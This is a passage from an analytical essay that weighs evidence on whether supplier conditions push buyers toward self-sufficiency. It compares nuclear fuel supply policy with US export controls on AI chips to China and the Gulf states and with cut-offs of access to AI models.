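If a buyer can easily make its own centrifuges, a supplier gains little by refusing to sell them. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. According to MIT News, he also interviewed the programmes' technical directors. He concluded that nearly all states could make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or export-controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) counts 21 programmes and reports that 14 countries succeeded with minimal staff and technical resources. On this account, lack of access to technology held countries back at first, but stopped doing so in the 1970s and 1980s.

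Kemp's finding matters much more for weapons than for reactor fuel, because one bomb takes only a small fraction of the enrichment that a large reactor needs every year. A small, inefficient plant is therefore enough for a government that wants a few bombs, though not for one that wants cheap electricity. As a result, conditions on fuel have the least influence over governments that want weapons, which are the ones suppliers worry about most.

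His sample includes only countries that had centrifuge programmes, so it shows what a determined government can do but not why governments start such programmes. Counting successes also ignores how long they took, since a fifteen-year programme counts the same as a five-year one. Lisa Koch (2019) examined delay as one of the secondary effects of supply controls. A supplier may reasonably value a delay even if the plant eventually opens.

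Countries that seek nuclear weapons usually get help from other states, companies and smuggling networks, according to Carnegie's (2010) introduction to a talk by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig. This does not contradict Kemp, who asks what countries could have done alone, because help that a country could have managed without may still save it years.

### Does more nuclear technology lead to weapons?

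Critics of conditions often compare them with generous supply, but three sets of findings suggest that some kinds of generous supply are unsafe. Kroenig linked weapons programmes to "sensitive" assistance, meaning enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. Matthew Fuhrmann linked them to peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements, a much broader category, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow to the IAEA's technical aid on the fuel cycle. Miller summarises this research as showing that countries that received more of each were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

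Kroenig's result supports denying enrichment and reprocessing plants, but it has little bearing on the terms a supplier should attach to reactor fuel. Fuhrmann's result is harder to interpret because a signed agreement doesn't mean that anything was delivered. More than twenty countries in his data signed agreements related to nuclear power and never began building a power reactor. A government that already wants a bomb also has good reason to sign agreements, so the ambition may have led to the agreements rather than the reverse.

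Help can even hold a programme back, as Alexander Montgomery argued in *Stop Helping Me* (2013). Brazil's experience fits this argument, since the country spent years on West Germany's jet nozzle process, which never produced fuel commercially.

Miller's 2017 article looked at power reactors rather than agreements. He listed 28 states that had a power reactor running or under construction at some point between 1945 and 2009 and did not pursue nuclear weapons. Some of them, such as Finland and Japan, had hostile or nuclear-armed neighbours. Four of the 28 had considered a bomb without taking major steps towards one: Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia. Another 17 countries sought weapons after 1954, and only five of them had started a power programme first.

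This is a good record for nuclear power, but it doesn't quite support the case for conditional supply. Japan, the Netherlands and West Germany are among the 28, and all three built enrichment plants. Miller counts them as restrained because his outcome is weapons. A study of whether buyers became self-sufficient would have to count them as buyers that did.

His main comparisons were these:

| | No power programme | Power programme |
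| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only operating reactors | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| The same, counting reactors under construction too | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons seekers that acquired a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| Yearly chance that a weapons seeker faced US sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

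The first two rows point in opposite directions, and both rest on very few events. The percentages imply only 15 new weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. The 0.17 per cent figure represents one start in 592 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), and the 0.51 per cent figure represents four starts in 780.

Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, so Miller ran nine regressions, most of which controlled for such differences. In seven, countries with power programmes were less likely to seek weapons, but none of the nine effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. In the model that used his broadest definition of a power programme and controlled for wealth and industry, having a programme multiplied the odds of seeking weapons by 1.4, while industrial capacity multiplied them by 7.24.

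With numbers this small, a study could easily miss a real effect. Suppose a power programme doubled the yearly chance of seeking weapons from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. By the standard formula, a researcher would need roughly 12,000 country-years in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, and Miller had 780 in the smaller one. He acknowledges the problem but replies that most of his estimates were small and negative, whereas the conventional view implies a large positive effect. That is a fair answer to the claim that reactors are a major cause of proliferation, but it does not rule out a modest effect.

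### Do threats deter buyers or provoke them?

Miller explains the weak link by arguing that power programmes expose a country to scrutiny and pressure. He tested the claim about scrutiny on 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 weapons programmes. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in far fewer assessments when the country also had power reactors, but they overestimated it in 48.1 per cent of those assessments, compared with 15.2 per cent of the others. Reactors therefore seem to have made analysts more suspicious without making them much more accurate. The sample may also be biased, because governments choose which assessments to declassify and may prefer to keep embarrassing ones secret.

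Sweden illustrates the second part, dependence on imports, better than most of the countries above. It planned to produce electricity and bomb material in the same programme, using heavy-water reactors. But the heavy water came from the United States, and military use would have violated the spirit of their cooperation agreement. By 1963 Swedish officials had also concluded that light-water reactors running on enriched American uranium were the better financial choice. Those reactors came with American inspections, and Washington kept the price of enriched uranium low to encourage countries to choose them. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but this is a clear case of a buyer accepting conditions because the conditional product was cheaper.

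Lists of sanctions rarely include cases where the threat alone was enough. In his 2014 article, Miller argued that governments consider the likely sanctions before they start a weapons programme. Those that depend on American trade and protection drop the idea if they believe the threat. Those with little to lose go ahead, and the United States then punishes them. Sanctions look ineffective because they fall mostly on the countries least vulnerable to them.

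The distortion can be large. Suppose twenty governments consider building a bomb. Fifteen decide against it because they depend on the United States. The other five start programmes, the United States sanctions them, and one gives in. Someone studying only the sanctioned countries would report a success rate of one in five, although the policy had stopped sixteen of the twenty.

Defenders of any policy can claim successes that nobody can see, so the argument needs a test. Miller dated the change to the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible. Using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, he showed that fewer pursued weapons after the change and that those that did were mostly isolated regimes. But much else changed in the same years. In a roundtable on Miller's later book published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, one reviewer pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began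 restricting the market at about the same time.

The same selection problem affects fuel cut-offs. Buyers that met the 1978 conditions were never cut off, so the countries on a list of cut-offs are largely those that refused. A threat also deters only if the target believes that complying will bring relief. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) calls this assurance crucial but often overlooked. South Africa, for example, lacked it when it doubted the American fuel offer of 1978.

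The best statistical support for the critics comes from Ariel Petrovics. In *The Right Tool* (2021), a paper from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, Petrovics objects that earlier research scored policies only as successes or failures, which leaves out the possibility that pressure makes the target more determined to proliferate. In *Nuclear (De)Proliferation* (2018), Petrovics analyzed more than 8,000 country-year observations from 1945 to 2012 and found that the most common coercive tactics were more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it, and that the signal a policy sent about the target's security mattered most.

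Petrovics and Miller may both be right. A threat can dissuade a dependent country before it starts a programme, while pressure on a programme already under way mostly affects governments that have decided to bear it. Petrovics also attributes the danger to the target's fear for its security, and a licensing condition on reactor fuel is much less frightening than a military threat. Petrovics's result therefore supports the critics more when a supplier's terms look like part of a wider hostile campaign, as they did to Iran, than when they apply to a friendly customer.

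### Buyers with other suppliers

A buyer that dislikes one supplier's terms can try another before it builds anything itself. Gheorghe argues that competition among suppliers is the main explanation for the spread of nuclear weapons. She illustrates a buyer's bargaining power by noting that with ten possible suppliers, it can choose from 210 groups of four to bid against each other. In the 1950s India told Western governments just enough about its talks with their rivals to keep them interested. It got a better research reactor design from Britain than France had offered, and it avoided international safeguards by making separate arrangements with each supplier.

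The great powers try to stop this by organising the suppliers into a cartel that refuses to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants and demands full-scope safeguards on reactors. Gheorghe expects this to be easiest when one power dominates and hardest when several compete intensely. To test this, she identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. She plotted the number of suppliers and transfers against the number of countries that had weapons or wanted the means to make them.

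Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. South Africa also gave up its weapons in the last of these periods. Transfers of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after the Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in 1975, and the number of countries seeking weapons or the capacity to make them soon began to fall too. That number should have risen if restrictions usually drove countries to build their own plants.

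This is evidence against a strong version of the push claim, but the timing fits Gheorghe's theory less closely than it appears to. Seven new weapons states appeared in thirty years, or about one every four years. If they had kept appearing at random at that rate, the chance of two or fewer between 1975 and 1990 would have been about 28 per cent, even without a cartel. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the lull after 1990, since the chance of one or none is about 2 per cent. But by then the Cold War had ended and many more countries had joined the NPT, which could also explain the lull. Gheorghe's fitted curves describe the trends without separating these causes, and the cartel both refused to supply sensitive plants and attached conditions to everything else.

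Much earlier, the US Congress had wanted to know whether American terms were driving customers away. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) found little evidence that the 1978 Act had caused lost sales. Most of the fall in the American share of reactor exports came too early for the Act to have caused it. But earlier nonproliferation policies had contributed to the loss of reactor orders from Brazil and Iran between 1975 and 1977.

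GAO reported in its 1981 review that, almost two years after the Act passed, European officials said they trusted the United States less as a supplier than before. They complained of repeated tightening, late licences and uncertainty about future terms. They said these problems were speeding up Europe's search for other suppliers, its stockpiling and its investment in its own production.

This is the most direct testimony from the period that conditions on supply push recipients to build their own technology. But it comes from officials with an interest in looser American terms, and most of the American actions that damaged confidence preceded the Act. Urenco and Eurodif also preceded the Act, which could at most have led them to expand. GAO could not quantify any of these effects. The Commerce Department argued that this was to be expected, because a buyer with many reasons to go elsewhere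 will seldom name just one, even if each contributes to the decision.

GAO also could not judge the Act as Congress had designed it, because the promised fuel guarantees never arrived. Other suppliers did not want to compete with the international fuel authority that the law called for, and some feared that buyers, who outnumbered suppliers, would control it. By 1981 American officials had settled for discussing a smaller emergency reserve.

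### The missing comparison

None of these works isolates the effect of a supply condition on whether a buyer later builds enrichment or reprocessing.

| Work | What the author compares | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kemp | Centrifuge programmes with and without foreign help | Working centrifuges |
| Kroenig, Fuhrmann, Brown and Kaplow | Technology, agreements or aid received | Seeking or acquiring weapons |
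| Miller, 2014 | Dependence on the United States, before and after credible threats | Starting a weapons programme |
| Miller, 2017 | Countries with and without power reactors | Seeking or acquiring weapons |
| Gheorghe | Periods with more or less competition among suppliers | Number of countries with weapons or seeking them |
| Petrovics | Policies towards possible proliferators | Reversal or further proliferation |
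| GAO | American nuclear trade before and after the 1978 Act | Sales, safeguards and foreign fuel plants |

GAO came closest, because it looked at foreign fuel plants as well as the conditions on supply, but it had no group of buyers unaffected by the Act to show what would have happened without it.

The Act suggests a natural comparison. Its main condition was new only for customers of the United States without full-scope safeguards, and customers that had joined the NPT already met it. A researcher could follow both groups from several years before 1978 and see whether the customers facing the new condition began more fuel plants afterwards. Gheorghe's list of 254 plants would supply much of the outcome data. It would be harder to record, for every buyer and year, which conditions applied, when the buyer learned of them, and what other suppliers were offering.

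The affected group, which included Argentina, Brazil, India, South Africa and Spain, would be tiny. Following five countries for ten years gives only fifty country-years. If 2 per cent of such countries would start a new enrichment project in any year without the Act, the expected number of starts over the ten years would be one. A condition that doubled the rate would raise it to two.

The actual number of starts was also about two, since Argentina began its secret project in 1978 and the Brazilian navy began its own in 1979. At a normal rate of 2 per cent, two or more starts would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. At 0.5 per cent, that would happen less than 3 per cent of the time, which would suggest that the Act contributed. The conclusion depends on how likely these particular countries were to start enriching anyway. Their rate was probably well above average, because governments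 that had refused to join the NPT tended to want few restrictions on their nuclear programmes.

That difference between the groups would remain a problem even with hundreds of countries. A researcher would have to match each affected buyer with an NPT member that had similar industry, enemies and earlier interest in enrichment. Argentina and India may have no such match.

Suppliers also choose whom to punish, which distorts the comparison in both directions. When they cut off a country because it is enriching uranium, as was partly the case with South Africa, cut-offs appear to cause more enrichment than they do. But suppliers also spare valued partners. Western Europe and Japan kept both their fuel plants and their American supply, so a researcher who recorded only actual cut-offs would count them as countries that built without any pressure. If American conditions did push some of them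 towards self-sufficiency, the researcher would miss that effect.

Comparing decisions within a country could reveal more than adding more countries. A government with both a natural-uranium reactor and a light-water reactor faces different supply risks for each, while its enemies, leaders and attitude to the NPT stay the same. If conditions on fuel cause substitution, its spending should shift towards the fuel whose supply has become less secure after officials learn of the new terms. Budgets and cabinet papers could show this, though governments with secret programmes are the least likely to have released them.

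## AI chips: China, the Gulf states and US allies

The US government will not let China buy the best AI chips on any terms, but it lets partners such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia buy them under security conditions. At times it has let China buy weaker or older chips under licence, but in 2026 the Chinese government kept most of those out.

### From denial to licences for China

American controls on AI chips rely on technical thresholds, so a designer can respond with a product just below them. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, began requiring licences to send China advanced chips or the machines to make them, which it would refuse by default. The thresholds covered how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, slowed the data exchange on its chips and kept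 selling them to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to those versions. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates far more slowly but has fast memory, so it suits running models better than training them.

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. It agreed to allow them again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. That December President Trump offered China the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20 but is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. His administration never approved the more advanced Blackwell chips (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Trump has since suggested that China could have them in two or three years, when they are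 no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

| Date | American decision | Type of policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | BIS presumes refusal for the best chips and for advanced chipmaking machines | Denial |
| October 2023 | BIS widens the thresholds to catch slowed-down chips | Denial of more products |
| December 2024 | BIS adds the fast memory that AI chips need | Denial |
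| April 2025 | The government stops H20 sales | Cut-off |
| August 2025 | Nvidia may sell the H20 if it shares the revenue | Conditional supply |
| January 2026 | BIS reviews H200 sales case by case | Conditional supply |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences to rent Chinese companies large amounts of computing abroad | Retroactive condition |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms for exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China and Macau. Shipments may not exceed half the number sold to customers in the United States or delay any American order. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that the chips incur a 25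 per cent tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China.

These terms mostly protect American buyers and the American lead. None requires China to stop making its own chips, so a Chinese company could accept every condition and still buy from Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. The checks on buyers may also be weak. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* reports that *The New York Times* found no sign of activity at the registered address of one approved company, New Matrix.

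### Licensed chips that China kept out

China's government had discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip before the H200 was on offer. In July 2025, about two weeks after the US government agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip could report its location or be shut down remotely. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back door. Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the H20.

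The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2026. Licensing data released by a House committee show that the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 (Head Topics, *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*). Yet in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that very few H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By late August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Reuters 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). China was issuing import licences one at a time, and most of the chips that the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). On 17 November Nvidia said it had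 stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason.

CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two unnamed people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. At an assumed $25,000 each, those chips would cost $15 billion. Kessler had said in July that hardly any had arrived, and Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales to China of all licensed chips of that generation in the quarter to 25 October. The 600,000 figure is therefore probably too high, unless Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stock as sold.

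China's government wants autonomy in chips much more than Chinese buyers do. Companies wanted more American chips than the government allowed. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow. Chinese officials reportedly planned to permit limited H200 purchases for training models but wanted companies to run the models on Chinese processors.

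### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from overseas rental and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Renting made it less urgent for these companies to find domestic chips and gave the United States more control than selling them the chips would have.

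BIS moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows a data centre anywhere will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The limit is about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States.

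For the data centres, this is an unusually strong form of retroactive condition. BIS maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023 (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)). But it had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, and had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). A Malaysian company that bought Nvidia chips to serve Chinese tenants could reasonably have thought it was complying.

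The rule's effect depends on enforcement, which has been poor against smuggling. On 1 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to House lawmakers that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, after denying it for years (The Straits Times, *We love you, Jensen*). If the United States closes both routes, Chinese companies will need to replace well over a third of the computing they were expected to have. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures but extended its suspension of export curbs on critical minerals. State-backed media renewed their calls for technological self-reliance (*Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026)).

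### What China can make

Estimates of Chinese output vary, and the companies publish little. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though as the official in charge of the controls he had reason to prefer a low number. In September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Even if Huawei met that plan, it would make fewer 910Cs in a year than the number of chips the United States approved for Chinese buyers in six months.

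Manufacturing is one limit on China's ability to make its own AI chips. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has blocked their export to China since 2019. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, instead exposes the same layer several times on older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Some of Huawei's processors were made outside China. In 2025 CSIS, citing government officials, reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than 2 million of their main components, which Huawei obtained through other companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the checks that such manufacturers must make on their customers.

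AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Korean companies make most of it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted its sale to China. Huawei had stockpiled this memory before the restriction, and said in September 2025 that its next chips would use memory of its own design. Stockpiling before controls take effect can make an industry look more self-sufficient than it is.

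Huawei makes up for slower chips by using more of them, much as C-DAC did with India's PARAM. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared a Huawei system of 384 910C chips, which reached about 300 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second), with an Nvidia system of 72 Blackwell chips, which reached about 180. Each Huawei chip was therefore about a third as fast, and the Huawei system used nearly four times the electricity for 1.7 times the computing. Cheap power makes the extra electricity use tolerable, but using five times as many chips is hard for a country that is short of them.

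Chinese chipmakers look stronger when measured by market share. James reported in August 2026 that domestic chips had come to dominate the Chinese market. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, although it later recovered a little, with sales of 2.4 billion dollars in one quarter. These shares leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. They also reflect US and Chinese restrictions as much as the quality of Chinese chips, and a maker can hold nearly all of a closed market without producing enough chips to meet demand.

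### Did the controls start China's chip drive?

China's early efforts to build its own chips cannot have been a response to the 2022 rules, because they began years before. The government started its chip drive in 2014 with a national investment fund of about 139 billion yuan. The next year, its *Made in China 2025* plan set a target for China to make 70 per cent of its industries' core components and materials by 2025. Huawei announced its first Ascend 910 AI chip in 2018.

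Later funding is harder to interpret because American pressure on Chinese technology companies began before 2022. Washington briefly cut off the phone maker ZTE in 2018, put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, and stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020. China set up a second fund of about 204 billion yuan in 2019, months after the Huawei listing, and a third of 344 billion in 2024. The third was about as large as the first two combined, but the second was already 1.47 times the size of the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, 44 billion less than its actual size. These figures don't show an abrupt break, although three funds are too few to establish a trend and the figures exclude tax breaks and local subsidies.

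Firm-level evidence, including the increases in research spending and patenting that Liu and colleagues measured, suggests that Chinese companies respond to restrictions. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) used patents from both countries to measure how far their technologies had separated in each field. Greater separation was associated with more Chinese patents but lower productivity and market value among Chinese firms.

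American suppliers may also withdraw further than the rules require. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani and colleagues, 2024) compared suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with other American firms. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the government had not targeted, and together lost about $130 billion in market value. Chinese companies that were not restricted therefore also had reason to fear losing their American suppliers, which raises p in the decision rule.

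These studies support the view that controls redirect effort inside China. However, they cover many technologies and mostly measure patents, spending and share prices. They can't show how many extra AI chips Chinese factories make because of the controls, or whether those factories would have made them a few years later anyway.

### A protected market for Huawei, or a slower rival

Huang argues that restricting sales gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its products before it competes abroad. He told Congress in December 2026 that the United States must not repeat the mistake it made with 5G telecommunications, according to IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*. He stands to gain from the sales, but his reasoning is sound. Customers who buy Nvidia chips also write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes switching to Huawei later more expensive.

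Supporters of denial think China would pursue self-reliance whatever the United States sold it, so selling chips helps Chinese AI developers now and doesn't stop Huawei later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2026 that sales would even boost China's chip industry, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called controls on chipmaking machines crucial to the American lead (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026)). Rubio's point is about the machines, whereas Huang's is about chips. Refusing to sell chips increases demand for Chinese ones, but machine controls make it harder for Chinese factories to meet that demand, which raises D, the extra cost of home production in the decision rule.

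The H200 offer partially tested Huang's argument. When the United States reopened the market, China's government closed it to protect its own producers, which suggests that it wanted autonomy even when US chips were on offer. But Washington had stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and restored them three months later, so Beijing had good reason to doubt that the H200 would stay available. Its refusal fits both a long-standing preference for autonomy and a distrust that the controls created.

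The effect of banning chip exports to China depends largely on whether demand or manufacturing capacity limits Huawei's output. Suppose Chinese companies want 2 million AI chips in a year and Chinese factories can make only 800,000. China could then import up to 1.2 million chips without taking sales from domestic makers, and banning those imports would not increase Chinese production that year. The high price of H200 servers suggests that China is in roughly this position. A ban would still encourage investment in future factories, since investors could count on customers, but the lack of advanced chipmaking machines would continue to limit what those factories could produce.

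Better data could help decide between the two positions. Monthly orders for Huawei's chips before and after April and July 2025 would show whether customers moved to Huawei when the H20 became unavailable and moved back when it returned. If SMIC's advanced production lines ran at full capacity throughout, the H20 ban cannot have raised output much in the short run. Comparing chips with industries that faced no US controls would help estimate how much self-reliance China would have sought anyway. Beijing's future import decisions would also help. If it lets in more Nvidia chips whenever domestic makers fall short and fewer when they catch up, it is protecting its domestic market, and the United States cannot end that protection by selling more.

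On present evidence, the chip controls probably increased demand for Chinese chips and strengthened a policy China had already chosen, while the controls on machines and memory slowed China's progress. Huang is therefore probably right that the chip controls add to China's incentive to build its own chips, and wrong to imply that American sales would remove that incentive.

### Terms for the Gulf states and allies

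The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025 tried to put chip sales to the rest of the world under one set of published conditions. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy freely, and countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most other countries were each limited to 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s, but companies that met security standards could qualify for more. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as giving access to buyers and countries willing to accept such safeguards. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced models.

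In May 2025, days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Companies and allied governments had objected to the limits. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so buyers had no settled terms to plan around for eighteen months. The administration negotiated separately with the most important buyers.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, under security assurances that the US and UAE governments supported, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. In May 2025 the two countries announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones, prevent diversion of the chips, and finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those it built at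 home. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

Export approvals came later and covered fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or the equivalent, for the Emirati company G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, subject to security and reporting requirements. The UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licences for further purchases. This lets the United States check repeatedly that they are keeping their promises, but it also gives the buyers reason to worry each time about whether they will get the next licence.

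In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export packages of American chips, data centre equipment, models, security and applications. The programme is meant to keep countries from choosing Chinese technology. A buyer that takes the whole package would find it more expensive to change suppliers later, which increases American leverage without any new condition on use.

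### Checking where a chip is

A ban on resale works only if the supplier can find out where its chips went. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location verification to stop buyers from redirecting legally exported chips to China (China Money Network, *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*, 2026). Nvidia offers customers optional software it has built that can indicate which country a chip is in, but it has opposed making this compulsory. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang described a related system called Fleet Intelligence and said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

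One proposed way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message from a computer at a known location. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 400 kilometres of the computer. A chip registered in southern Malaysia that answers a computer in Singapore this quickly cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can also cause delay.

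Location checks would not prevent remote rental, since a chip can stay in Malaysia while a Chinese company uses it. They would also strengthen the suspicions that China's regulator raised about the H20 in 2025. A buyer that fears interference may doubt that proving its location is all the chip can do. Verification would therefore reassure the supplier but raise k, and possibly p, for the buyer.

### Local data centres full of American chips

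No Gulf buyer has responded to the American conditions by developing a competitive AI chip. They have bought from more companies instead, almost all of them American. Humain signed agreements with AMD and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia, and G42 has worked for years with the American chip designer Cerebras. Having several suppliers protects them if Nvidia raises its prices or runs short, but does little to protect them from US export restrictions, because BIS controls the exports of all four companies.

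Buying from Huawei would offer more independence from the United States, but Huawei has few chips to spare, and BIS warned in May 2025 that using its Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules. A week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement within a day. Malaysia has since moved closer to American demands. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

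US allies with more industry have done somewhat more to develop their own chips. South Korea has several companies that design AI chips, and the European Union has funded work on European processors for years. Both also plan large purchases from Nvidia for projects that governments often call "sovereign AI". In October 2025, Nvidia and South Korea announced that the Korean government and leading Korean companies would get more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. The European Commission plans to raise 20 billion euros for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, but Europe does not make comparable chips itself.

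Local ownership does bring some control. The owner decides which customers come first, keeps its data under its own laws, and no longer depends on a foreign cloud company that could close its account. It would keep its installed chips if the United States stopped exports, but it would need replacements within a few years.

The November 2026 rule extends American control to chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre starts providing Chinese companies with computing above the threshold, its owner needs permission from BIS, even for chips it installed years earlier.

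## AI models: API cut-offs, restricted releases and open weights

A country with Nvidia chips still needs a model to run on them, but models are much easier to replace than chips. A customer that loses one model can often switch to a competitor's within days. To depend less on any developer, it can download an existing model and adapt it. Training a new model takes far more computing power, and almost no country can also make the chips. Someone who says that a cut-off made a customer "build its own AI" may mean that the customer adapted an existing model, trained a new one, or made its own chips as well.

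| Response | What the recipient needs | Who can still stop it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch supplier | A new account and some changes to its software | The new developer | Windsurf offering Google's Gemini in 2025 |
| Adapt open weights | A downloaded model, training data and rented chips | Chip and cloud companies | Cursor's Composer 2 |
| Train a model | Much more computing, data and research staff | Chip and cloud companies | DeepSeek's models |
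| Build the whole supply chain | Chip designs, factories, machines and memory | Nobody, once it works | China's unfinished effort |

### Chinese users switched to existing models

OpenAI never listed China among the countries where it offered its API, but many Chinese developers reached it through intermediaries. In June 2024 OpenAI told them it would enforce this existing restriction by blocking their traffic from 9 July. Some companies could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service. Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu, which were already selling their own models, offered those who lost access free use of these models and help with switching.

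Most of these users switched to another supplier. The cut-off cannot have led to the creation of the models they moved to, or of DeepSeek, which began in 2023 and released its second main model two months before the cut-off. Chinese rules had also required government approval for public AI services since August 2023, so a company building a consumer app already had good reason to choose a domestic model. The new customers may have helped Chinese developers grow, although free offers increase user numbers faster than revenue.

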